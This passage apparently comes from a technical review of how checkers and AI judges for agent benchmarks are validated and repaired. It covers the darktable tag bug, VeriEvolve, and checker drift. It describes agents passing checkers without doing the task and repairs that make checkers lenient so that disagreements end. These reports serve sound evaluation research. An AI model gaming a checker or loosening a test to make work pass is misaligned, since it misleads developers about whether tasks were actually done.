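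The selection of items can also make a checker look more accurate than it is. Shi and colleagues report that their checkers and judge agreed on 99.5% of the items that the judge passed. This figure leaves out the items that the judge failed, which are the ones that would expose false acceptances, so a checker that passed everything would score 100%. Guan and colleagues did examine agreements, and their annotators confirmed the shared verdict in 85 of 86 cases.

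### Why adjudicators should decide first

There is another reason to doubt the figure of 366 out of 371. Before labeling a case, Guan and colleagues' annotators read the judge's scores and reasoning. They also had the script's verdict and logs, and a language model's analysis of the discrepancy. The judge's scores came with an argument and the script's pass or fail did not, which may have swayed the annotators toward the judge.

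Rosset and colleagues measured how reading such an argument affects human verdicts. They built a judge for web tasks, called the Universal Verifier, and hired annotators to grade 106 runs. At least two people graded each run. The annotators first saw only the task, the unscored criteria and the run. After recording their verdicts, they saw the judge's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. Cohen's kappa between the human and judge verdicts on outcomes rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The annotators changed 34 of their individual verdicts, about one in six. Of these changes, 33 were toward the judge, and 31 were from success to failure.

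Some of these changes were real corrections, so deference doesn't explain the whole rise in kappa. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator had approved the run because the agent set the right filters, then learned from the judge that a cheaper car was still visible in the results. In another run, the agent listed services for a UPS location that appeared in none of the screenshots, and the annotator had accepted the services because they sounded plausible. But the annotators didn't clearly move closer to each other. Their raw agreement on outcomes rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, while their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53.

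These figures allow a rough test of the *SWE-Cycle* result. In Rosset and colleagues' study, the human majority disagreed with the judge on about 22 runs before the annotators saw its reasoning and on about ten afterwards, so more than half of the dissent disappeared. Guan and colleagues' annotators declined to side with the judge in five cases. If reading its reasoning had removed the same share of their dissent, they would have declined in about a dozen cases without it, and the judge would still have been right in 97% of the disagreements. If it had removed three quarters of the dissent, the figure would be 95%. The effect could be larger still, because these annotators never had to commit to a view of their own. A second researcher carried out a "blind" check of 48 cases and found one error, but the paper doesn't specify what was hidden from that researcher. The judge was probably better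 than the scripts, but the 98.6% figure doesn't reliably measure how much better.

The 120-task comparison seems less exposed to this problem, because Wei and colleagues say they sent the runs to people first and scored them automatically afterwards.

Adjudicators should therefore decide before they see either verdict. They need the task text, the frozen run and direct access to the final state, so that they can open the file or query the database themselves. Including some cases on which the graders agreed also helps, because adjudicators then can't assume that something is wrong. Once they have recorded a decision, they can read both graders' reasons. They should change the decision only if they can point to a step, file or log line that settles the matter, as the annotator could with the cheaper Porsche. Keeping the labels from before and after they read the reasons lets the developer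 see how often the judge's arguments changed their minds, and in which direction.

### Automated attribution

Human adjudication is slow. Guan and colleagues' annotators averaged one task an hour, and at that rate 371 disagreements would take one person more than nine working weeks. Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, automate part of this work with a 2026 system called AutoTriage. It determines whether a coding agent's failed run was the agent's fault or the result of a defective task, such as one with an ambiguous description, a broken environment or a test that fails at random. Its judge is itself an agent that works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where it can run code and tests and read the error logs. The researchers tried three models, each with three levels of access: text only, read-only access to the files, and the full sandbox.

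The published abstracts of *Verifying the Verifiers* give different numbers. One covers two benchmarks and 158 human-labeled cases. It gives the kappa between human annotators only as above 0.84. It gives AutoTriage's kappa on the software engineering benchmark as 0.83, which it describes as "90% of human inter-annotator agreement". Another abstract covers only the software engineering benchmark and gives a kappa of 0.929 between humans and 0.833 for AutoTriage. The two are consistent, since 0.833 is 90% of 0.929, and 0.84 is presumably a lower bound for both benchmarks together. None of the abstracts gives AutoTriage's kappa on the second benchmark, so the evidence for its near-human performance comes from only one.

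If defective tasks caused half of the failures, a kappa of 0.833 would mean about 92% correct attributions, assuming the human labels are right. That is far above the 61% needed in the earlier example. But AutoTriage chooses only between the agent and the task, while a repair loop must also consider that the judge may be wrong. AutoTriage also examines only failed runs, so it can't find false acceptances.

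GPT-5.2 Codex with the full sandbox got the best result. How much the sandbox helped depended on the model, so a developer can't rely on it to make up for a weak one. Hu and colleagues also found that weaker models blamed the task too often, constructing plausible defenses of the agent without finding the real cause. In a repair loop, the repairer would then receive correct checkers along with convincing arguments for making them more lenient. A developer who tests an automated attributor on labeled cases should therefore count wrongly blamed checkers separately from wrongly cleared ones.

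### Sending each discrepancy to the right repair

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, use human experts in place of the AI judge. Their benchmark has 100 long office tasks, such as reformatting a paper or building a payroll sheet, and its checkers test 2,009 criteria across these tasks. Experts open a file produced by an agent and score it on each criterion. The team runs the checker on the same file only after the experts have finished, so that its verdict can't influence them, and then compares the two sets of scores.

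The fix for each discrepancy then depends on its cause. If the code doesn't do what the criterion requires, the team corrects the code. If the criterion is ambiguous, the team sends it back to be rewritten. If the experts have interpreted a clear criterion differently, they agree on a common standard. If the agent found another reasonable way to do the task, the team extends the checker to accept it.

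Suppose a task asks for body text with 1.5 line spacing, and the checker fails a document that an expert passed. If the checker misread the units in which the file stores spacing, the code needs correcting. If the agent set the spacing on each paragraph and the checker looked only at the document's default style, the checker should accept both methods. If the document has single-spaced captions and it is unclear whether captions count as body text, the criterion needs rewriting. In any of these cases, a coding model told only that the checker should have passed the document might make the checker accept any line spacing. That would remove the disagreement, but the checker would then also pass documents whose body text has the wrong spacing.

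Zhou and colleagues repeat the cycle until the checkers are "sufficiently aligned" with the experts. They report neither a threshold for this nor a final agreement rate, so it is hard to say how well the procedure worked.

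## Repairing a checker that rejects correct work

Zhou and colleagues need experts to open and score every file. Wei and colleagues use an AI judge, so their loop can repair a checker after a disagreement without human help. The loop, which they call a self-evolving verification layer, found and fixed the darktable bug.

The checkers are Python programs, one for each of 33 desktop applications, with an average of about 18 commands each. A command reads part of the application's state or tests it, for example by checking whether a certain tag exists. A coding agent writes the program, documents the commands and tests them on the running application. The loop starts only after the program has passed these tests, so it is meant to find the bugs the tests missed.

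### The loop step by step

1. For each application, the system generates about 15 easy-to-medium tasks. These calibration tasks serve only to find bugs in the checker, not to score agents.
2. A strong agent attempts each task in a desktop sandbox. The system records the steps and stores the final state, and from then on the run is frozen.
3. The judge examines the steps, the screenshots and the final state, and gives a verdict on each criterion.
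4. The checker grades the same final state separately.
5. A comparator lines up the two sets of verdicts and attributes each disagreement. It discards those it attributes to a real failure by the agent and passes on those it attributes to the checker.
6. A coding model repairs the checker. It may change the code that tests a criterion, the commands that read the application's state, and the documentation. It may not change the run, the stored state, the task or the expected result.
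7. The repaired checker grades the same final state again. Steps 6 and 7 repeat until the checker agrees with the judge on the criteria that the comparator attributed to the checker, or until the budget runs out.
8. After a repair, the system records the mistaken assumption and its correction as a lesson about that application. Models can use the lesson later, when they extend the checker or write new tasks.

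The limits in step 6 keep the coding model from removing a disagreement by making the task easier. The documentation counts as part of the checker because later stages use it to match new tasks with commands, so a mistake in it could produce faulty criteria.

Some applications write changes to disk only when someone saves the file. In normal grading, Wei and colleagues' software attempts a final save before the checker runs. A developer who freezes runs in step 2 should also attempt a save before storing the state, or the checker may reject finished work that was never written to disk.

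Wei and colleagues describe a looser loop on the project's website. In that version, the repair stage is optional, the agent seems to run again in each round, and the script edits "the verifier or task spec" when the graders disagree. The graders could then come to agree because the agent acted differently or the task changed, even if the checker still had its bug. Anyone who adopts the published code should check which version it follows.

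### The darktable bug and its repair

The darktable task has ten criteria. Three concern the imported images, one requires that the tag batch_processed exist, three require that it be attached to each image, and three concern the star ratings. The judge passed the agent, Kimi K2.6, on all ten, while the checker failed it on the four about the tag.

Darktable stores information about tags in two files. The tags table in data.db lists each tag's number and name, and the tagged_images table in library.db pairs image numbers with tag numbers. To check whether an image has the tag batch_processed, a program must get the image's tag numbers from library.db and look up their names in data.db.

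The checker expected both tables in library.db. In simplified form, its query for one image was:

```sql
SELECT tag.name
FROM main.tagged_images AS link
JOIN main.tags AS tag ON tag.id = link.tagid
WHERE link.imgid = ? AND tag.name = ?
```

Here "main" is the file that the program has opened, which is library.db, and the question marks stand for the image's number and the tag's name. Because library.db has no table called tags, the database software returned an error instead of an answer. The repaired checker also opens data.db, under the name "data", and the third line of the query becomes:

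```sql
JOIN data.tags AS tag ON tag.id = link.tagid
```

The check for whether the tag exists uses the same query but now runs it on data.db. The coding model also corrected the documentation. The commands' names and arguments did not change, so existing tasks could still use them. On the same stored state, the repaired checker passed all ten criteria.

One bug produced four disagreements because all four tag criteria need the tag's name, and the other six criteria don't. The number of disagreements is therefore a poor guide to the number of bugs, so it makes sense to group disagreements by the code they share before repairing anything. The bug would also have lowered the run's score from 1 to 0.6, because Wei and colleagues score a run by the share of criteria it passes.

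They don't explain how the bug got through the checker's initial tests, which included both positive and negative cases. A negative test couldn't have caught it. In a test for a tag that doesn't exist, the query crashes and the checker counts the crash as a fail, which is the correct result for that test. Only a test with a real tag in the current version of darktable would have exposed the bug.

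If the checker had logged crashes separately from fails, a developer could have found this bug without a judge. None of the changes Wei and colleagues list affects how the checker handles crashes. If a future darktable update moves another table, the checker will probably fail correct work in the same way.

### What the repairs achieved

Wei and colleagues tested the loop on 450 simple calibration tasks, with up to three rounds of repair for each.

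| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Calibration tasks | 450 |
| At least one disagreement | 159 |
| Disagreement attributed to the checker | 76 |
| Repaired in round 1 | 47 |
| Repaired in round 2 | 15 |
| Repaired in round 3 | 6 |
| Still unrepaired | 8 |

If the attributions are right, the checkers were wrong on about 17% of these tasks, even though the tasks were simple and the checkers had passed their own tests. This is a strong reason to try checkers on real runs before using them. The number of distinct bugs may be well below 76, because tasks for the same application share commands.

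The first round repaired 62% of the cases. The second repaired 15 of the remaining 29, or 52%, and the third repaired six of the last 14, or 43%. More rounds might have settled a few of the last eight, but a case that remains unrepaired after three attempts may have the wrong attribution. Wei and colleagues don't say what they did with these eight. The safe choice is to drop the affected criteria until someone has inspected them.

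Wei and colleagues contrast the 76 checker errors with agent failures, so in most of the other 83 tasks the agent presumably failed and the judge missed it.

In this test, "repaired" means that the checker came to agree with the judge. The 68 successes out of 76 therefore measure how often the coding model produced agreement, and some of the repairs may be wrong. Better evidence comes from the 120 tasks that people had graded, where agreement between the checkers and the human verdicts rose from 85.2% to 94.1% after the repairs. The judge matched people on only 79% of these tasks, so it seems to have been less accurate than even the unrepaired checkers. A judge can apparently help improve a checker more accurate than itself, provided the loop acts on the right disagreements.

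This evidence has some gaps. No whole number of tasks out of 120 gives 85.2%, and Wei and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. They sometimes apply the loop to finished benchmark tasks as well, and they don't say whether any of the 120 had been through it. They also didn't test a simpler alternative, such as letting a coding model review the checkers without a judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the disagreements.

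The 8.9-point gain in agreement with people is also not split by type of error. The repairs might have removed false rejections on 8.9% of the tasks and added no false acceptances, or removed false rejections on 12% and added false acceptances on 3.1%. Agreement would rise equally in both cases, but in the second the benchmark would now reward some failed work.

### How a bad repair can pass

The loop accepts any repair that makes the checker agree with the judge, even a bad one. Suppose the coding model had responded to the missing table by counting a crashed query as a pass. The checker would have passed all ten darktable criteria, in agreement with the judge, and the loop would have stopped. Every later run would then have passed the four tag criteria, even if the agent never created a tag. The actual repair was good, but the evidence for that is the query and the layout of darktable's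 files, since the bad repair would have produced the same agreement.

A correct attribution can also lead to a bad repair if the judge is slightly wrong. Suppose the agent had tagged only the first two images, but the judge credited it with all three. The broken checker fails all four tag criteria, and the comparator correctly attributes the disagreements to it. Once the checker reads data.db, it gives the right verdict on all four, including a fail for the third image. But the judge still passes that image, and the comparator has already attributed the disagreement on this criterion to the checker. Under the stated stopping rule, the loop then requires another repair of a check that works. The comparator could prevent this by attributing the remaining disagreements again after each round, but Wei and colleagues don't say whether it does.

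The repair therefore depends heavily on the comparator. It is presumably a language model too, and Wei and colleagues do not report what evidence it uses or how often people would agree with its attributions. If it wrongly attributes a disagreement to the checker, the coding model will rewrite correct code until it matches the judge's mistake. If it wrongly attributes one to the agent, the loop discards the disagreement and the bug stays in the checker. Errors that the checker and the judge share produce no disagreement, so they never reach the comparator.

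People also misattribute failures, often blaming the model when the checker is at fault. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on which agents revive old scientific software or write engineering programs from a specification. They found 28 defects in their own checkers and other grading materials, and had first blamed the model for all but one. These are all confirmed defects, so the result doesn't show how often people misattribute failures in general. But it suggests that a developer who sees a strong agent fail should inspect the checker before accepting the failure.

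Liu and colleagues also found ways to expose false rejections without a judge. They solved every case with the method the specification prescribed and recorded the size of the error. The prescribed methods didn't meet four of the tolerances, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. They also looked for failing programs that gave the same answers. Three models had calculated identical foreign-currency amounts that differed from the reference answer, because the reference used a scale factor that the specification never defined.

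This kind of agreement is a reason to inspect the checker but doesn't prove it wrong. In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference value, and the reference was right. The polygon had edges that crossed each other. The software that produced the reference repaired the polygon before measuring it, while the grading software measured it as it was. The models may also share a mistake.

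A repair loop could collect similar evidence by running several agents on each calibration task, instead of the one that Wei and colleagues use. In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) also don't treat one failed run as enough evidence of a checker error.

### Which bugs the calibration tasks expose

A strong agent solves most easy tasks, so the calibration tasks should expose mostly false rejections. Wei and colleagues don't report how many of the 76 checker errors were false rejections or how many repairs made a checker more lenient. The one case they describe in detail is a false rejection.

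Liu and colleagues' audit also found mostly false rejections. Of the 28 defects, 24 made checkers reject correct work and two made them accept wrong work. False rejections may not be 12 times as common, though, since false acceptances are harder to notice.

The comparator's categories may make the imbalance worse. The comparator separates agent failures from checker errors, but a false acceptance is both, because the agent did the task wrong and the checker passed it. If the comparator labels such a case an agent failure, the loop discards it. A safer rule for agent failures would repair the checker if it passed the criterion and leave it unchanged if only the judge did.

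The darktable query shows how a possible false acceptance can survive a successful repair. The full version also accepts nested tags, which darktable writes with a vertical bar, as long as the last part has the right name, so an agent that created "archive|batch_processed" would pass. Perhaps it should, but the task asked for a tag called batch_processed, and someone ought to decide whether a nested tag counts. The repair didn't change this part of the query because a run in which the agent creates the plain tag doesn't test how nested tags are handled.

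The other gap is in retesting. Wei and colleagues rerun a repaired checker on the frozen state that exposed the bug, but they don't report rerunning it on states where an agent had failed or repeating the initial tests, with their negative cases. A repair to a shared command can change verdicts on other tasks, and the script on the website handles only one task at a time. In *VeriEvolve*, by contrast, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) accept a revised checker only if it still rejects the states that earlier versions wrongly accepted and keeps its verdicts on all earlier test states.

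Wei and colleagues' loop already produces suitable material for such a retest. Each time the comparator attributes a disagreement to the agent, the system has a frozen run with a failed criterion, often a run that looked good enough for the judge to pass it. The loop discards these disagreements, but the stored states would be easy to keep. If a repaired checker passes one of the failed criteria, either the repair or the earlier attribution is wrong, and a person should look at it.

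Wei and colleagues also apply the loop at random to finished benchmark tasks, which should help find false acceptances. These tasks are harder, and even the best agent they tested, GPT-5.4, fully completed only 68.3% of them, so the runs contain much more wrong work for a faulty checker to accept. Wei and colleagues give no separate results for this step, so it is unclear whether it found any false acceptances. A checker can become steadily more lenient if repairs only correct false rejections, so it is worth counting from the start how many repairs make it more lenient and how many make it stricter.

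### Why the judge doesn't set the scores

Although the judge found dozens of checker bugs, Wei and colleagues score the benchmark with their final checkers because these agreed with people more often than the judge did, and because others can reproduce and audit their scores.

A mistake by the judge also does less harm during repair than in final scoring. During repair, a wrong verdict only raises a question about the checker, which the comparator can dismiss. If a bad repair gets through, someone can still find the faulty code. In final scoring, a wrong verdict would go straight into the agent's result, and with 1,000 tasks and eight agents, few people would ever look at it. A judge that is wrong on a fifth of tasks can therefore be useful for finding bugs but a poor choice for scoring.

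The final scores still depend on the judge, even though it takes no part in the scoring, because each of the 68 repairs ended when the checker returned the judge's verdict. If the judge was wrong in some of these cases, the checker will repeat its mistake on every future run. The recorded lessons can also spread the mistake to commands and tasks the system creates later. Storing the judge's verdict and reasons with each repair is worthwhile because a reviewer can then find the edits that relied on a bad judgment.

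## Repairing a checker that accepts wrong work

A loop that starts from disagreements can repair a false acceptance only if the judge notices the agent's mistake. If darktable's checker had ignored tags altogether and the judge had overlooked them too, every later agent could have skipped the tagging and still got full marks.

### Why false acceptances stay hidden

Developers tend to investigate failures rather than passes, and researchers who audit benchmarks often do the same. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The checker had rejected correct work in 10.7% of them, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. Because the sample contained only failures, the study could not measure how many passes were wrong.

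False acceptances are easier to find when someone deliberately damages correct work. When Zhang and colleagues deleted one block of changes from the reference solutions of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the official checkers still gave full marks on 36 of 106 tasks.

Wrong work that passes a checker usually looks right, so it may fool a judge too. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models assess AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most models approved over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four of the 14 models rejected it raised the share of invalid feedback caught to only 31%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current judges are probably better.

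How often a judge accepts wrong work depends heavily on its design. Rosset and colleagues measured how often judges passed web runs that people had failed. On two sets of runs, the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark passed 45% and 60% of them, and the later WebJudge passed 22% and 40%. Their own Universal Verifier passed only 1% and 8%, though it also failed almost a third of the runs that people had passed. A strict judge is still the better choice for finding false acceptances. Its false alarms take an adjudicator some time to check, but when a judge misses a mistake that the checker also accepted, there is no disagreement to review.

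People miss these mistakes too. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs from another benchmark that human annotators had marked as successes and considered eight of them failures under their own guidelines.

### Comparing a weak agent with a strong one

VeriEvolve, a system that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, finds the checker's mistake by comparing a wrong state that a weak agent got past the checker with the state a strong agent produced on the same task. It doesn't use a judge for this.

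Li and colleagues tested VeriEvolve on *MCPMark* (2025), a benchmark in which agents work with files, databases, websites and online services. Each task comes with a checker written by experts. Li and colleagues used these expert checkers to find errors in their own, but the models in VeriEvolve never received the expert checkers' code or verdicts. GLM-5.2 was the weak agent. Anthropic's Claude was the strong agent and also wrote VeriEvolve's checkers, test states and repairs.

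For each task, the method works as follows:

1. A model reads the task text and the starting state and specifies several test states. At least one completes the task, one plainly fails it, and others are near-misses. Software builds each state in a separate copy of the environment.
2. A model writes a checker that can only read the final state. It revises the program until it accepts at least 90% of the correct test states and rejects at least 80% of the near-misses.
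3. The system freezes the checker and uses its scores to improve the agent's workflow, which consists of prompts for understanding the task, planning, acting and inspecting the result. The search ends when the checker accepts a state or after at most 15 rounds.
4. If the weak agent's accepted state is wrong, the system compares it with the strong agent's state. It removes differences known to come from the environment and groups the rest, for example into missing files and changed contents.
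5. It keeps only the differences that matter according to the task text.
6. For each of these, a model builds a pair of test states that are otherwise alike. The state with the difference must fail, and the state without it must pass.
7. A model makes a small edit to the checker. The system accepts the edit if the checker passes the strong agent's state, fails every weak state that earlier versions wrongly passed, handles the new pairs correctly and keeps all its earlier verdicts on test states.
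8. The system freezes the revised checker, and the weak agent tries again. Steps 4 to 8 can repeat up to three times.

Freezing the checker during the search ensures that a higher score comes from a change in the agent's work, not from an easier test.

Two real states usually differ in several ways, so a coding model told only to reject the weak agent's state could base its check on an unimportant file name. The pairs are meant to prevent this, since the two states in each pair differ only in the detail that should decide whether the work passes. On a task called debugging, a model failed in all four attempts to rewrite the checker without a pair. When given a pair and told to make only a small edit, it found the missing check in two or three attempts. Li and colleagues changed both things at once, so it is unclear which helped more.

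The state that must pass also guards against an overly strict repair. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 agent tasks. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79–96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21–70% of correct ones. In the records the researchers analyzed, at least 88% of the false rejections came from checkers that failed every solution to their task. Such a checker would correctly reject every test state that must fail. The researchers traced some of these cases to models that had never confirmed that a correct solution passed.

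### The structure_mirror repair

In the *MCPMark* task structure_mirror, the agent must copy a folder tree without its files. It must leave out any folder that directly contains more than two files and add "_processed" to folder names that contain a digit. Every empty folder in the copy needs a placeholder.txt file containing the folder's path.

A model wrote five test states for this task. One was a complete copy. The other four were a state with no copy, a copy without the "_processed" endings, a copy containing a folder that the agent should have left out, and a copy without placeholders. The first checker gave the right verdict on all five states, but it looked for placeholders in only five of the eight empty folders. The copy without placeholders couldn't expose this bug because it lacked all eight, including the five that the checker looked for. A state that lacked only one of the other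 three would have exposed it.

GLM-5.2 then produced a state that lacked three placeholders. The checker didn't look for them, so it passed the state. The state differed from Claude's in three groups of differences: missing folders, missing placeholders, and empty folders. A model turned these into three pairs of test states and added the three paths to the checker's list with three lines of code. The revised checker gave the right verdict on all 11 test states, accepted Claude's state and rejected GLM-5.2's. When GLM-5.2 tried again, it reached a state that the external checker accepted too.

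The revised checker probably still has a gap, because a longer list of required files doesn't rule out unwanted ones. In a separate development run on the same task, a checker that had been repaired once accepted a copy with 11 extra placeholder files, but the external checker rejected that copy. In a third run, a second repair added a check for extra files and folders. Fixing one false acceptance doesn't make a checker complete, and how much a repair covers depends on which mistakes the weak agent happens to make.

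A fixed list also works only for one starting state. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the task text the same and changed the agent's starting data. One task in the project-tracking service Linear required the agent to assign an item to someone and preserve the item's status. A checker had the status "Active" hard-coded from the data used by the model that wrote it. When the item started as "Dormant", the checker rejected work that kept that status and accepted work that changed it to "Active". A developer who varies the starting states should have the checker compute the required folders or values from each one.

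A fault in the environment triggered a second repair in Li and colleagues' main run on structure_mirror. After the system archived GLM-5.2's state, file-synchronization software created a duplicate folder in the working copy. The loop treated the duplicate as the agent's mistake, built a pair of test states, revised the checker and ran 15 more rounds of search. Li and colleagues excluded this repair from their results. Comparing the archived states would have avoided it, so a loop should confirm that a frozen state still matches its archived copy before looking for differences.

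### What the results show

Li and colleagues built checkers for all 30 file tasks in *MCPMark*, and these agreed with the external checker on all 141 test states. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Claude wrote both the checkers and the test states, so anything it overlooked in a task could be missing from both. On 122 states that agents produced later, the checkers agreed with the external checker on 113, wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected six. Those 122 aren't a random sample, since the system had stored only the state that the checker ranked highest in each round.

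| File tasks passed, out of 30 | GLM-5.2 | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| First round, VeriEvolve's checker | 8 | 24 |
| First round, external checker | 6 | 27 |
| After the search, VeriEvolve's checker | 21 | 30 |
| After the search, external checker | 18 | 30 |

An imperfect checker was evidently good enough to guide a search, since GLM-5.2 went from passing 6 tasks to passing 18 on the external checker. Claude went from 27 to 30, which could be chance. Li and colleagues ran each search once and didn't compare it with simply giving the agent the same number of attempts, so some of GLM-5.2's improvement may come from the extra attempts.

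The three false acceptances were 4% of the 75 wrong states among the 122, but 14% of the 21 tasks that GLM-5.2 passed at the end. The search stops as soon as the checker accepts a state, so each wrong state is another chance for a false acceptance, which then becomes the final result. Two of the three errors were present in the first round, and the one on structure_mirror appeared during the search. A developer who tests a checker on a fixed set of states may therefore underestimate how many of an agent's passes will be wrong.

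The repairs removed all three false acceptances.

| Task | What the first checker missed | GLM-5.2 after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| structure_mirror | Three placeholders and their folders | Solved the task |
| uppercase | Differences in the exact text, including the final line break | Still failed |
| debugging | The corrected code wasn't there | Still failed |

The agent's score fell on uppercase and debugging because the checker had become more accurate. Someone who accepts repairs only when scores go up would have rejected both repairs.

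Writing the test states and editing the checkers also took few tokens, about 64,000, or under 1% of the total for this stage. Nearly all the rest went into running GLM-5.2 again. A developer who only wants a better checker can skip the new search and save most of those tokens, but won't find out whether the agent can exploit another gap.

### Finding the mistake without an external checker

VeriEvolve's main limit is that it relied on an external checker to find the false acceptances. Checkers also had to reach 85% agreement with the external checker to be used in the search, and each of the strong agent's states was checked against it before the loop used that state as a reference. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. The models made the repairs without seeing the external verdicts, but those verdicts determined where a repair began. A developer who already has an expert-written checker has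 little need for a second one, but without it can't tell which three of GLM-5.2's 21 accepted states call for a repair.

Li and colleagues tested a possible substitute after the fact, a rule that flags the weak agent's state whenever the checker accepted it but it differs from the strong agent's accepted state. They also tried narrower versions of the rule.

| What the rule flags | States flagged, of 21 | False acceptances caught, of 3 | Correct states flagged, of 18 |
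|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Any difference except final line breaks | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Different file contents, ignoring final line breaks | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Missing, extra or empty files and folders | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Only files or folders that the weak agent lacks | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Flagging every difference would have caught all three errors, but it would also have wrongly flagged 10 of the 18 correct states. Most of the harmless differences were in file contents. None of the narrower rules catches all three errors, because the errors are of different kinds. On uppercase, for instance, the two states differed only in final line breaks, so a rule that ignores those misses the error.

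The broad rule would save a modest amount of human effort. Someone would read 13 states instead of 21, though it helps to know exactly where each state differs from the reference. Using the rule as an automatic trigger is risky because the filter in step 5 would have to dismiss ten false alarms, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether it can. If a false alarm got through, the acceptance rule in step 7 would require the revised checker to fail the weak agent's correct state.

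Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, had already tried a similar comparison with a better reference, the fix written by a project's own developers. They took patches that three coding tools had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They then had a model try to write new tests on which each patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. The model succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. One of these was meant to stop the mathematics library SymPy from wrongly rejecting coordinates as imaginary under a certain setting. The patch switched off the check under that setting, so SymPy also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

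The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently. They found 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51 because the task text didn't specify the behavior in enough detail. In one case, it didn't say whether part of a saved figure should still be accessible after loading. So 29% of the inspected patches were definitely wrong, close to the 3 out of 13 in Li and colleagues' test. Both results suggest inspecting a state that differs from a reference rather than automatically changing the checker.

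### If the strong agent is wrong

The comparison also assumes that the strong agent did the task correctly. Across all environments, Claude produced 36 final states that VeriEvolve's checkers accepted, and the external checker rejected one of them. That state never became a reference, so nobody knows how it would have affected a repair.

A wrong reference could do harm in several ways. Suppose that in structure_mirror Claude had read "more than two files" as "two or more" and left out a folder that belongs in the copy. If the checker didn't look for this folder, it would accept both Claude's state and a correct state from GLM-5.2. The comparison would then list the folder as an unwanted extra. If the model in step 5 misread the text in the same way, it would build a pair of test states with the wrong labels, and the revised checker would fail correct work. Step 7 would also reject any repair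 that correctly required the folder, because a revision must accept the strong agent's state.

If both agents make the same mistake, the comparison finds no difference and the checker keeps accepting the wrong work. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models are especially likely to share wrong answers, so using a more accurate model as the weak agent may hide more of these errors. Using models from different companies does not remove the risk. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all gave wrong answers to six of 46 difficult science questions. In VeriEvolve, Claude also wrote the checker and chose which differences to keep, so without the external checker, one misreading could affect every step.

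A separate check of the reference state is therefore worthwhile. In Wang and colleagues' work on self-evolving environments, one agent produces a passing state and another audits whether that state completes the task, without seeing how the first agent produced it. A person could do the same audit, since each task has only one reference and the auditor needs to read only the task text and the final state.

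Strong agents can't always supply a reference, though. Claude supplied one for all 30 file tasks in the study but for only three of the 15 database tasks. No wrong state passed the database checkers, so no repairs began. Those checkers may have been sound, or the agents may never have come close enough to a solution to expose a gap.

### Producing wrong work on purpose

Developers can also look for false acceptances without waiting for an agent to make a mistake that exposes one. Ning and colleagues take a correct final result, change the starting data so that the result is no longer correct, and test whether the checker still accepts it. Of 192 checkers written by two DeepSeek models, 11 still accepted the result. In one task, the agent had to collect all files of a certain kind, but the checker's list contained only eight of the nine. This checker had given the right verdict on all 12 of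 its ordinary test states, yet it accepted a result without the ninth file. The method doesn't need a strong agent, because whoever changes the data knows the new correct result.

Another approach is to have agents try to pass the checker without doing the task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that agents could do this on 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks (16%). They keep a repair only if a solution that does the task still passes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) for what appears to be the same set of runs.

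## How a checker drifts toward the agent it grades

The agents in those experiments exploited gaps that the checkers already had, but a repair loop can also create new ones. Each repair starts from something an agent did, and the easiest way to settle a disagreement over a failed run is to make the checker accept that run. After enough of these repairs, the checker accepts what the agent does instead of what the task requires. This problem, called checker drift, can develop without any obvious mistake because each repair can look reasonable on its own.

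### Telling drift from a valid new route

Some checkers ought to be loosened. In the Teleport task, the script gave zero to an agent that had defined each configuration name once and referred to it elsewhere. Loosening the script to accept this solution would have been legitimate, because the solution was valid and the script's author hadn't foreseen it.

To tell widening from drift, a developer can check whether the task text alone justifies the change. The developer writes the change as a general rule, then shows the old rule, the new rule and the task text to a person or model that hasn't seen the run. The change is a widening if work that meets the new rule but not the old one would still complete the task, and drift otherwise.

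*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of research on tests written by language models, notes that a sorting task requires the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input, but doesn't require tied items to keep any particular order. Suppose a checker compares an agent's sorted list of invoices line by line with a reference and fails the agent for swapping two invoices with the same date, while the judge passes it. One possible repair checks that the dates never decrease and that every invoice appears exactly once. Another checks only the dates. Both would end the disagreement, but the second would also pass a list with half the invoices missing. Only the first follows from the task text. If the agent had also lost an invoice and the judge hadn't noticed, only the second repair would have ended the disagreement, and a repair loop that stops once the checker and judge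 agree would have pushed the coding model toward it.

Sometimes the task text doesn't make clear what counts as correct, as with darktable's nested tags. The task's author then has to decide and put the decision in the text. If the developer changes only the checker, they are in effect basing the requirement on what the agent did.

### What drift does to the scores

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 600 are correct. The checker rejects 60 correct runs and accepts 40 wrong ones, so it passes 580 and reports a success rate of 58%. A judge then reviews the 420 runs the checker rejected. It passes 57 of the 60 correct ones, but also 72 of the 360 wrong ones.

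| | Correct runs rejected | Wrong runs accepted | Accuracy | Reported success rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
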